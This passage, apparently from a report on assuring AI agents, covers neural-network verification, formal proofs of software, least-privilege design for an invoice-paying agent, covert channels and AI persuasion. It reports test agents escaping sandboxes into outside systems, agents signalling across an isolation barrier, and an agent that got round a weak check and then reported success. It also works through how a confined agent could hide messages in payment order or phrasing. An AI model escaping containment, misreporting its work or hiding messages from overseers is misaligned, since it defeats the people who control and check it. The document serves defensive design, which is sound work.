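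Splitting on a ReLU whose total could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 10 such ReLUs give 1,024 cases and 40 give about a trillion. Verifiers avoid most of this work by using *branch and bound*. They split on one unit, recalculate the bounds in each half, and split again only where the bounds are still too loose. A smaller set of inputs also reduces the splitting needed, because more units keep the same sign across the whole set.

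No known method avoids the blow-up in every case. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a simple property is NP-complete. A fast method for every such question would therefore give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none today.

This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to choose true or false for variables a, b, c and so on, so that every clause in a list holds. One clause might be "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, the unit max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network also needs two more units per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1. In the range from 0 to 1, max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether some input makes all these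 quantities zero is therefore the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks that encode random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them.

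### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in this competition every year since 2020. In 2026 the main track had 13 verifiers and 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earned 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table gives the winner's results on six groups of tasks.

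| Property | Adjustable numbers in the network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft follows ten collision-avoidance rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A sentence keeps its label when reworded | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| A small photo keeps its label, out of 200 possible labels | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| A road sign keeps its label | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
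| A large photo keeps its label | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A small photo keeps its label, in a network of the transformer type | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifiers have become much better at the aircraft tasks, which date from the Reluplex work. At that time, each task took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three verifiers now settle all 186 tasks, with a limit of about two minutes per task.

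How hard a network is to verify depends on the operations it uses as well as its size. The competition's winner proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million adjustable numbers, but only 123 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use a wider range of operations than ReLU networks, and bounds on those operations are harder to keep tight. Nearly all language models are transformers, but the transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties. However, the people who set the tasks had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not expose a verifier that reports false proofs.

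Participants proposed the tasks and voted on them, so the 94% is not the chance of success on an outside network. Almost a third of the tasks concern the tiny sentence classifiers in the table, and without those the winner's rate is 91%. One group of tasks gives a better idea of the limits. Its proposer trained six image networks specifically to be provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, for up to 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% of the properties remained unsettled overall, and 14% for the worst network.

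Training for provability also lowers accuracy. On a standard set of small photos with ten possible labels, the networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 labelled only about 57% of unaltered photos correctly. For about 35% of photos, the verifier could prove that the label stayed correct under every allowed change.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 returned at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed verifier returned 94 such answers. The winner returned one, on a set of tasks in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. A company that relies on one of these proofs therefore has to include the verifier in its trusted base. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require machine-checked proofs.

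Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. For 2026, the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on a fixed setup. They say an input very close to the boundary could still count as a violation on one machine and not on another.

### Randomised smoothing

A verifier that calculates bounds must follow every operation in the network. *Randomised smoothing* only requires running the network many times, so it works on much larger ones. The user makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and takes a vote among the network's answers. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability p > 1/2 on a noisy copy, then the vote has the same winner for every input within a distance

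R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this in 2019. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input and move with it. The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the inputs that receive the winning answer lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. With p = 0.99, the boundary starts 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. Since σ is 0.5, moving the input by 1 brings the centre two standard deviations closer and leaves the winning answer with about 63% of the vote. Once the input has moved 1.16, the centre reaches the boundary and the vote is tied.

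The user has to estimate p from samples, so the result is a statistical bound. If 300 noisy copies all give the same answer, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound of 0.99 on p, which is just enough for the radius of 1.16. Even three million copies, all agreeing, would only double the radius, to about 2.4.

The radius is also smaller than it sounds. A photo for the largest network in the competition consists of 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 spread evenly over the photo changes each number by 0.003, less than one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee also applies to the vote, so the company would have to run the network hundreds of times on each invoice instead of once.

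### Why robustness is not harmlessness

A network is robust if its answer doesn't change for nearby inputs, even if that answer is wrong. A network that names the same account for every invoice is perfectly robust, but it is harmful if the account belongs to a fraudster. Checking whether the answer is right requires separate information, usually a label that a person gave to the original input.

The guarantee also covers only inputs inside the region. A fraudster who adds a paragraph of instructions to an invoice changes thousands of pixels completely, which puts the new scan far outside any region a verifier could handle. The agent could be provably robust around every invoice in the archive and still follow the fraudster's instructions.

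For text, even defining "nearby" is hard. The sentence tasks in the competition are based on questions such as whether a chatbot is a robot, which people may have a right to have answered truthfully. Each question was reworded in several ways, and a language model turned every version into 30 numbers. The property to prove is that a small network gives the right label to every point in the smallest box containing all the versions. It was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these failures may never occur in practice, because a box may contain points that match no sentence. A proof also does not cover every way of asking the question, because another rewording with the same meaning may fall outside the box.

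Proofs about networks come closer to safety when the inputs and outputs are physical quantities. The aircraft networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write rules about which advice is acceptable in each situation. For another group of networks, which plan the flow of electricity through a grid, the property is that the plan does not exceed limits such as the capacity of a power line by more than a tolerance. The winner settled 68 of the 69 tasks in this group. Nobody has a similar description of a misleading report in terms of the numbers that enter and leave a language model.

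### Bounding what a language model writes

It is not yet possible to follow every operation through a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses bounds to study how the second layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million adjustable numbers, distributes its attention among the words of a text. For input changes of at most 0.001, its method certified answers to about 48% of 480 questions about this attention on one measure, while a method from the CROWN family certified 0.2%. These results concern attention within single layers and do not bound what the model writes.

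*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing the prompt. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. For a fixed prompt, the probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A program can calculate this product exactly without any information about how the network works inside.

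BEAVER computes bounds on the probability P that a response passes some test. It keeps a tree of possible beginnings and always extends the most probable one that it has not yet finished. When a response is complete, it runs the test. At any moment,

(total probability of responses that passed) ≤ P ≤ 1 − (total probability of responses that failed).

Suppose the prompt contains one invoice, and the test is whether the response names a listed account. At the start, P could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If BEAVER finds that the model names one listed account with probability 0.90, the range narrows to 0.90 to 1. If it then finds that the model names an unlisted account with probability 0.03, the range becomes 0.90 to 0.97. The remaining 0.07 belongs to responses that BEAVER has not reached. The bounds are correct at every step, so the company can stop whenever the range is narrow enough.

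Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, testing for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if P is below a chosen threshold. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. They also applied BEAVER to randomly drawn prompts to bound the share of risky prompts in a whole distribution. For every task and every model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they considered were risky.

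These headline results prove that prompts are risky. Proving that a prompt is safe is harder, because BEAVER has to account for responses that together carry nearly all the probability, whereas it can prove risk by finding enough bad ones. That is feasible for an account number, where a few answers may carry almost all the probability. But if a report is 200 tokens long and the most likely token at each step has probability 0.9, no single report has a probability above 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. BEAVER would then have to examine at least 1.4 billion reports to cover 99% of the probability.

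The bound is also only as meaningful as the test. BEAVER accepts any test that always gives the same verdict on the same response, including one that uses another language model as the judge. If that model fails to detect a cleverly worded overcharge, BEAVER will correctly calculate the probability that a response passes the test, but not the probability that it leaves the manager well informed.

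Other methods give statistical bounds instead, and Moon and Varshney describe two of them. C3LLM samples conversations of several turns, which reveals failures that single-question tests miss, and calculates a confidence interval for the rate of harmful outcomes. It uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for counts. If 10 of 50 sampled conversations ended with the agent agreeing to pay an unlisted account, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 10% to 34%. Lumos is a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts and running statistical tests on it, for example on models that interpret driving scenes. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies a statistical bound to a model together with its safety filters, and can also search for filter settings that keep the risk below a chosen level.

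Long conversations are difficult for these methods because guarantees for single turns multiply, as the daily payment guarantees did. A 99% guarantee per turn falls to about 61% over fifty turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by grouping similar stages of a conversation and bounding the risk within each group and at each transition between them. In its tests on six language models, the measured safety was higher than the certified bounds. Like the payment tests, these sampling methods don't account for a fraudster who chooses the inputs.

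### Does undecidability rule out proofs of safety?

Some people argue that no amount of progress will help because a general proof of safety is mathematically impossible. Their argument rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

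In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They assume that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, contains a program that can run every other program and whose input may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they consider impossible in both theory and practice.

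Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, a procedure that could determine whether any given program does harm. For any program A, we could build a program B that runs A in a sealed environment and then, if A finishes, pays a fraudster. B does harm exactly when A finishes, so checking B for harm would determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

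This proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program. Some programs can still be proved safe. For example, a program that prints the number 7 and stops is harmless by any reasonable definition, and anyone can prove it by reading the code. Engineers who want a guarantee can write a program whose safety is easy to prove, rather than try to verify an arbitrary one.

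The theorem doesn't apply to the networks in the verification competition, because they carry out a fixed number of operations and always finish. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, a verifier that will always settle a property of a ReLU network if it has enough time. The exponential computation time is a serious obstacle, but better methods have already reduced it for many networks.

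An agent that can write and run its own programs is closer to the kind of system Alfonseca and colleagues consider. For such an agent, the theorem implies that a checker required to answer yes or no for every program will sometimes be wrong or never answer. The checker can instead be allowed to answer "unknown", and the company can refuse to run any program that the checker has not proved safe, though this will exclude some harmless programs. Wadhwa and colleagues face the same limit with insecure code. No test can recognise it in every case, so they settle for a fixed test that always gives an answer.

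The company can also change what the programs are able to do. In the argument above, B is harmful because it can pay anyone. If every payment has to go through a function that refuses unlisted accounts, B can't pay an unlisted fraudster, whether or not A finishes. The company can prove this without answering Turing's question about A.

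## Proving the software around the network

The function that refuses unlisted accounts is ordinary software, as is almost everything else around a model. Programmers wrote its rules in a language with an exact meaning, so engineers can reason about it line by line. To prove it correct, they need a specification, the program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker for the proof.

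Take a function that looks up an account a in a list of n accounts. The specification is that it answers "yes" if a is on the list and "no" if it isn't. The program counts the entries it has checked, i, starting from 0:

while i < n, compare the next entry with a; if they match, answer "yes"; if not, add 1 to i. When i = n, answer "no".

A "yes" is correct because the function has just found a match. For "no", the proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round the loop. The invariant here is "none of the first i entries equals a". It is true at the start because i = 0 and there are no entries to check. If it holds before a comparison and the next entry doesn't match, it still holds after i goes up by 1. When the loop ends, i = n, so the invariant covers the whole list. The proof also has to show that the function never reads past the end of the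 list and that the loop ends, which follows because i rises every time. None of these steps depends on the length of the list, so the proof covers every list.

Engineers write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program whose language can express the code, the specification and each step of the reasoning. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used proof assistants. A small part of the proof assistant, the *kernel*, checks every step against fixed logical rules.

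### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

The kernel rejects any proof with a step that breaks the rules, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on this, and so does *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which deals with agreements between AI agents and accepts proofs from any model.

An untrusted author can still cheat by changing what surrounds the proof. It could weaken the specification or add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. From the axiom "every account is on the list", a model could prove that any payment is allowed. The company therefore has to control what the theorem says and check which axioms the proof uses. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of AI agents that write and verify security software, describes an agent that got round a weak check and then reported success.

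The kernel also has to be correct. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel's correctness matters most when nobody can read the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the result the next day.

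Some proofs bypass the kernel for part of the work. Lean's native_decide command runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without a kernel check. This saves time on huge calculations, but it adds compilers and code libraries to the trusted base. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) used the command in a proof that took about 478,000 hours of processor time. Its authors also gave Lean a toy checker whose compiled code came from an older version of its definition, and Lean accepted a proof of a false statement. Since anything follows from a false statement, a mistake like that could make any theorem provable. The paper then described a second proof in which the kernel evaluates every check.

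### What proofs cost before AI

The two classic examples of verified software are seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls which programs can use which memory and devices. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into processor instructions. Its proof shows that the instructions do what the C program does.

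Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the effort as twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert. These are person-years; the seL4 team finished its main proof in 2009, only a few years after starting. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C, or roughly 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, one person would need more than a century to verify a 50,000-line payment system.

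The best independent evidence for such programs is impressive, but it doesn't fully support Tom's Hardware's description of them as "bulletproof" against flaws in their code. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to eleven C compilers and found errors in all of them. CompCert's errors lay outside its proof. Some were in an unverified early stage of the compiler, and others came from its description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

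### Microsoft's SymCrypt

AI agents have since taken over much of the proving. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust code for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, using 237,000 lines of Lean. Some of the Rust code was already in use and some was experimental. They found minor flaws in the code already in use.

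Their tools take the half-translated form that the Rust compiler produces on its way to machine code and turn it into a mathematical function in Lean. Agents then prove that the function meets its specification. One simple example computes the remainder when a whole number x, smaller than 6,658, is divided by 3,329, without doing a division:

r = x − 3,329 × ⌊1,290,168 x / 2³²⌋.

The brackets mean "round down". Because 1,290,168 is 2³²/3,329 rounded up, the bracketed part is 0 when x is below 3,329 and 1 when x is between 3,329 and 6,657. The result is therefore x or x − 3,329, which is the right remainder. The program would fail if an intermediate number were too large for the processor's 64 bits or if the subtraction went below zero, so Lean also requires a proof that neither can happen. Lean's tools prove all of this automatically.

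A computer could try all 6,658 inputs to this function. But the same library contains a function that transforms 256 such remainders at once, which gives it more than 10⁹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

Ho and colleagues took about six months to verify that larger function the first time. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to specify, program and verify another algorithm. The researchers don't present the comparison as a measure of AI's contribution, because their other tools improved over the same period.

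Most of the remaining human work is on the specifications. Ho and colleagues copy the official cryptographic standards into Lean, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare them side by side. They run the Lean version on official test examples. They also prove properties that a correct standard should have, for instance that decrypting a message undoes its encryption.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

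In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof, in which its system AlphaProof Code verified security properties of libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol (the rules for exchanging keys and messages).

Ho and colleagues have to trust the Rust compiler. DeepMind's agents avoided this by working on compiled code, the instructions that an Arm processor runs under Linux. Proofs about compiled code require an exact description of the machine, so the agents first defined in Lean how each instruction, the memory, the system calls and Linux processes behave.

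People and several AI models wrote the specification, and human experts reviewed every part of it, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), which quotes DeepMind's announcement. Libnanews' *Signal* says the specification covers two stages of the protocol. In the first, PQXDH, two people set up a shared secret even if one is offline. In the second, the Triple Ratchet, their devices keep replacing the keys, so that a thief who steals one can read little with it. The agents proved that messages stay confidential, that they come from the right person, and that certain protections survive a temporary break-in to a device.

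The proof runs to about 6.5 million lines of Lean. About 1.2 million cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the compiled instructions carry out the protocol. Agents then audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to check. The specification and machine description that people must trust total about 26,000 lines, according to Libnanews, the only one of these outlets to give the figure. At 50 lines a page, they would fill about 500 pages, compared with 130,000 for the proof.

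The work took four weeks and built on earlier efforts. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company began helping Signal formally analyse PQXDH in 2023. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the Signal Foundation had also verified smaller parts of the code, as part of a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app. DeepMind did the work for free and Google would not disclose its cost, so outsiders cannot compare it with seL4's.

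Press accounts differ on how complete the proof is. Tom's Hardware calls it a complete formal proof of the code that implements Signal's encryption, while The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* describes a proof of parts of the protocol. ETV Bharat quotes DeepMind as claiming that Signal's "core cryptographic code" delivers the protections its experts specified. That claim is narrower than "complete" suggests, and it fits Libnanews' account. According to Libnanews, the proof uses assumptions in place of the low-level cryptographic components, so it would miss an error in one of them. Given those assumptions, the proof probably runs from the chosen properties to the compiled instructions. It leaves out the rest of the phone app and versions for other kinds of processor. Tom's Hardware adds that it probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to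 copy messages.

As a test, the researchers put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, and Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* gives the same account. The Indian Express writes that the system identified the flaws and showed that the old versions could not be formally verified. A proof that code is insecure is stronger evidence than a failure to verify it, because agents can fail to find a proof for good code. The test was small, but it shows that the specification was strict enough to exclude two mistakes that real programmers had made. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they analysed.

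The researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. Ammann reached much the same view in her revised thesis for ARIA. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to an AI sitting exams it wrote itself.

### Scores and prices

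Agents are very good at proving programs correct when someone else supplies the specification. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), they proved every theorem in VeriContest, a public benchmark of Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark's creators had found that writing proofs was the main obstacle for leading models. These agents could retry whenever Lean reported an error, and even a cheap model on a low setting proved the fifty hardest theorems. The team doesn't yet know how well the result will carry over to the programs it verifies for customers, because it has to write those specifications from scratch.

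Scores on another benchmark are lower, partly because the models are older. *ProofCoder* (2026) used 200 statements about C programs from a competition for verification tools. Several earlier systems had proved between 12% and 36% of them. One configuration of ProofCoder, running on the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, proved 55.5% at an average cost of 52 cents. It proved 73% of the statements that a number never gets too large for its storage, but only 48% of those about loop invariants. A rival system improved substantially when the researchers gave it a newer model.

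*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a full verification of a library in actual use, completed in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in fees to the AI provider. That price excludes the human work of describing what each public function should do and supplying a library of trusted mathematical facts. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions written for particular processors.

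### How a correct proof can still mislead

The most common problem is probably a wrong specification. *FCP* (2026) tested code that language models had written from requirements in plain language. Of 1,535 requirements that the code had met in extensive testing, a prover confirmed that 1,517 held for every possible input. But in a task about gift cards, the models that formalized the requirements misread them in the same way as the models that wrote the code, so the prover confirmed the incorrect code on every requirement.

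People find such errors by comparing the specification with something outside the proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a program that derived encryption keys with items in the wrong order passed every proof, but it would have failed as soon as it tried to exchange messages with a correct program from another developer. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), human reviewers noticed that an AI-written protocol computed a key from two people's combined secrets, although neither person knew both. If a rule for the invoice agent is too strict, unpaid suppliers will complain within days, but a rule that is too lax may go unnoticed until a fraudster finds it.

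If the description of the machine is wrong, the same program may give different results on different computers. Symbolic Software (2026) reported a failure of this kind in libcrux, a cryptographic library with verified code. The library's developers traced it to a substitute for an instruction that only some processors have. Symbolic Software, which was in a public dispute with the developers at the time, also reported two bugs in the library's specification and one in a proof that the documentation called complete. Engineers can look for errors in a machine description by running the same instructions on it and on a real processor.

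A proof also assumes that the hardware calculates correctly. In 2021, engineers at Google reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines silently miscalculated. These faults usually make a result change when the same calculation runs again or on another machine, so a company can catch many of them by running important calculations twice.

A *side channel* is harder to notice because every output is correct, and the leak shows up only when somebody measures running time, power use or something similar. Suppose a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who measures how long the check takes can work out the first character, then the second, and so on. Ho and colleagues prove that SymCrypt's functions return the right results, but they don't prove that the functions leak nothing this way. The programmers try to write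 code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, and use separate tools to look for leaks in the compiled program.

A bug in the checker can let it accept an invalid proof. The bug may show up as a proof of something plainly false, as in the matrix example, or as a disagreement between two independently written kernels. Running a second kernel takes little effort compared with the other precautions.

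### What the proof leaves to the model

Even if the company had flawless proofs of all the software around its model, including the software that runs the network, it would know only that the model's outputs are exactly those its trained weights produce, not whether those outputs are any good. The model would still determine which listed supplier to pay, how much to request and how to describe an overcharge, although a proof about the action interface can limit which of its requests take effect.

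DeepMind's proof about Signal has the same limit. It covers who can read a message and who sent it, but not whether the message is true. A misleading report from the invoice agent would likewise pass through fully verified software and reach the manager unchanged.

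## Isolating the system and limiting its permissions

A company that can't tell whether a model's outputs are good can still limit what they affect. It first lists every channel through which the model could affect anything. It closes the channels the task doesn't need and keeps permissions on the rest to a minimum. It logs what passes through the open channels and decides in advance how to withdraw each permission if something goes wrong.

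The rule about permissions comes from the design principles for secure computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Under this rule, which they called *least privilege*, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. For the invoice agent, the company might end up with this list (the limits are invented).

| Channel | Does the task need it? | Permission |
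|---|---|---|
| Incoming invoices | Yes | Read them, in one folder |
| List of approved accounts | Yes | Read it; only staff can change it |
| Payments | Yes | Listed accounts only, up to $2,000 each and $50,000 a day |
| Email and the open internet | No | None |
| The agent's own notes from one day to the next | No | None; software wipes them every night |
| Error messages and usage figures for the technicians | No, but the technicians do | A fixed format with no free text |
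| Daily report | Yes | One page, to one manager |

It is easy to forget the technicians' channel, because it serves the people who run the agent and has nothing to do with invoices.

The company has to enforce these limits in software outside the model. Writing "pay listed accounts only" in the model's instructions doesn't enforce the limit, because the model can misread or ignore them. The payment program checks every request against the list and the limits. It also keeps the log on a disk that the agent can't reach, so the agent can't hide a payment by editing the record.

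To make revocation easier, the company lets the agent's permission to pay expire every evening, and a member of staff renews it each morning. If everyone forgets about the agent, it stops making payments. Staff also need a way to stop the agent during the day, and they should practise using it in advance.

As long as the payment program works, no unlisted account receives money, whatever the model requests. The agent can still pay the wrong listed supplier or pay too much, but the daily limit caps the loss. If a clerk reads the log every five days, wrong payments can cost at most $250,000 before somebody looks. The agent can also still send a misleading report, because it has to be able to write to the manager.

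### Covert channels

The first step, listing the channels, is harder than it looks in the table. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described what he called the *confinement problem*. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. The program might store the data where its owner can read it later, or hide the data in a legitimate output that the owner has to see, such as the bill for the service. Lampson also described *covert channels*, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same machine can detect the variation.

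An output that can take N distinguishable forms carries at most log₂ N bits of information. This limits the coded message that the agent could send through the order of its payments. 1,000 invoices can be paid in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 different orders, so the message can contain at most about 8,500 bits, or roughly 1,000 characters of text. Suppliers who compared when their payments arrived could read part of it. If the company fixes the order and timing, only one order is possible, so it carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

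Lampson called this remedy *masking*. The customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into the channel. Masking works less well for the report. If a page has 50 places where either of two phrases would do, the choices can carry 50 bits, enough for a 15-digit account number.

Covert channels are also a practical problem for AI developers. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents testing OpenAI's defences found a way to communicate across a barrier meant to keep them apart.

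### Systems that only answer questions

A program that can't call other programs and whose output nobody reads leaks nothing, but it is useless. The question-answering AI that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied in 2012 comes close to this extreme. They examined precautions such as physically isolating the system and resetting it between conversations so that it can't carry a plan from one to the next. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

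In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two narrower designs. In one, the system may only choose from a short list of answers. If the invoice agent could answer only "pay", "hold" or "ask a person", each answer would carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information. At 1,000 invoices a day, that could still add up to nearly 1,600 bits, so the company would also have to reset the agent between invoices.

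The other design removes the system's reason to manipulate its readers. Occasionally, at random, software hides an answer from everyone and scores it once the truth is known. Only these hidden answers count in training. Since nobody reads the answers that are scored, the system gains nothing by influencing people. The method would suit a question such as "Will the auditors find an overcharge on this invoice?", because the auditors' findings eventually answer it. It doesn't suit the report, because no later event settles whether a page of prose was misleading.

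James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy warned in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) may itself be dangerous. An AGI, a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, could tamper with the tests, copy itself to the internet or talk the testers into doing something harmful. A container therefore has to hold a system whose motives and abilities nobody knows and keep the test results trustworthy. In their 2017 guidelines, they added that it should protect against information leaks, attacks on its software from inside and manipulation of the staff.

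### The reader as a channel

Software can't close the last of these routes, because the system is useless unless people read its output. Those readers can also do things the system can't, such as asking staff to change the supplier list.

How much this matters depends on how well AI persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured AI's persuasiveness in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, reported in the June preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team came mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

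In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the average change in agreement minus the control group's.

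| Persuader | Preparation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Practised against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
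| AI limited to human speed and message length | | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | | 13 to 14 |

In most groups of human persuaders, the best four won between £250 and £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues. Even so, none of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

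The result for the limited AI is the most useful one for a company that wants to restrict its agent. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 50 words per message and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all groups the number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect very well. Capping the length of the report therefore probably weakens its power to mislead, but only to the level of an excellent human debater.

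The readers offered little protection against false claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as much as accurate ones, and they were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

The invoice agent's manager differs from these participants, who were strangers answering a survey with little at stake, talking to an AI that the researchers had told to persuade them. The manager can also check the accounts. The effect faded too, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 five to ten months later. That is less reassuring for the company, because a fraudster needs the manager's agreement only until the manager approves the account. A better protection is to have someone who never sees the report telephone the supplier to check each new account.

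### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026 several developers found that agents under test had acted on systems outside the test. The most serious case OpenAI has described happened in July, when its agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts four services besides Hugging Face, while Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, gives a total of four.

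OpenAI had restricted but not removed the agents' network access, and the test environment shared some infrastructure with other systems. The models were also running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay inside the test environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

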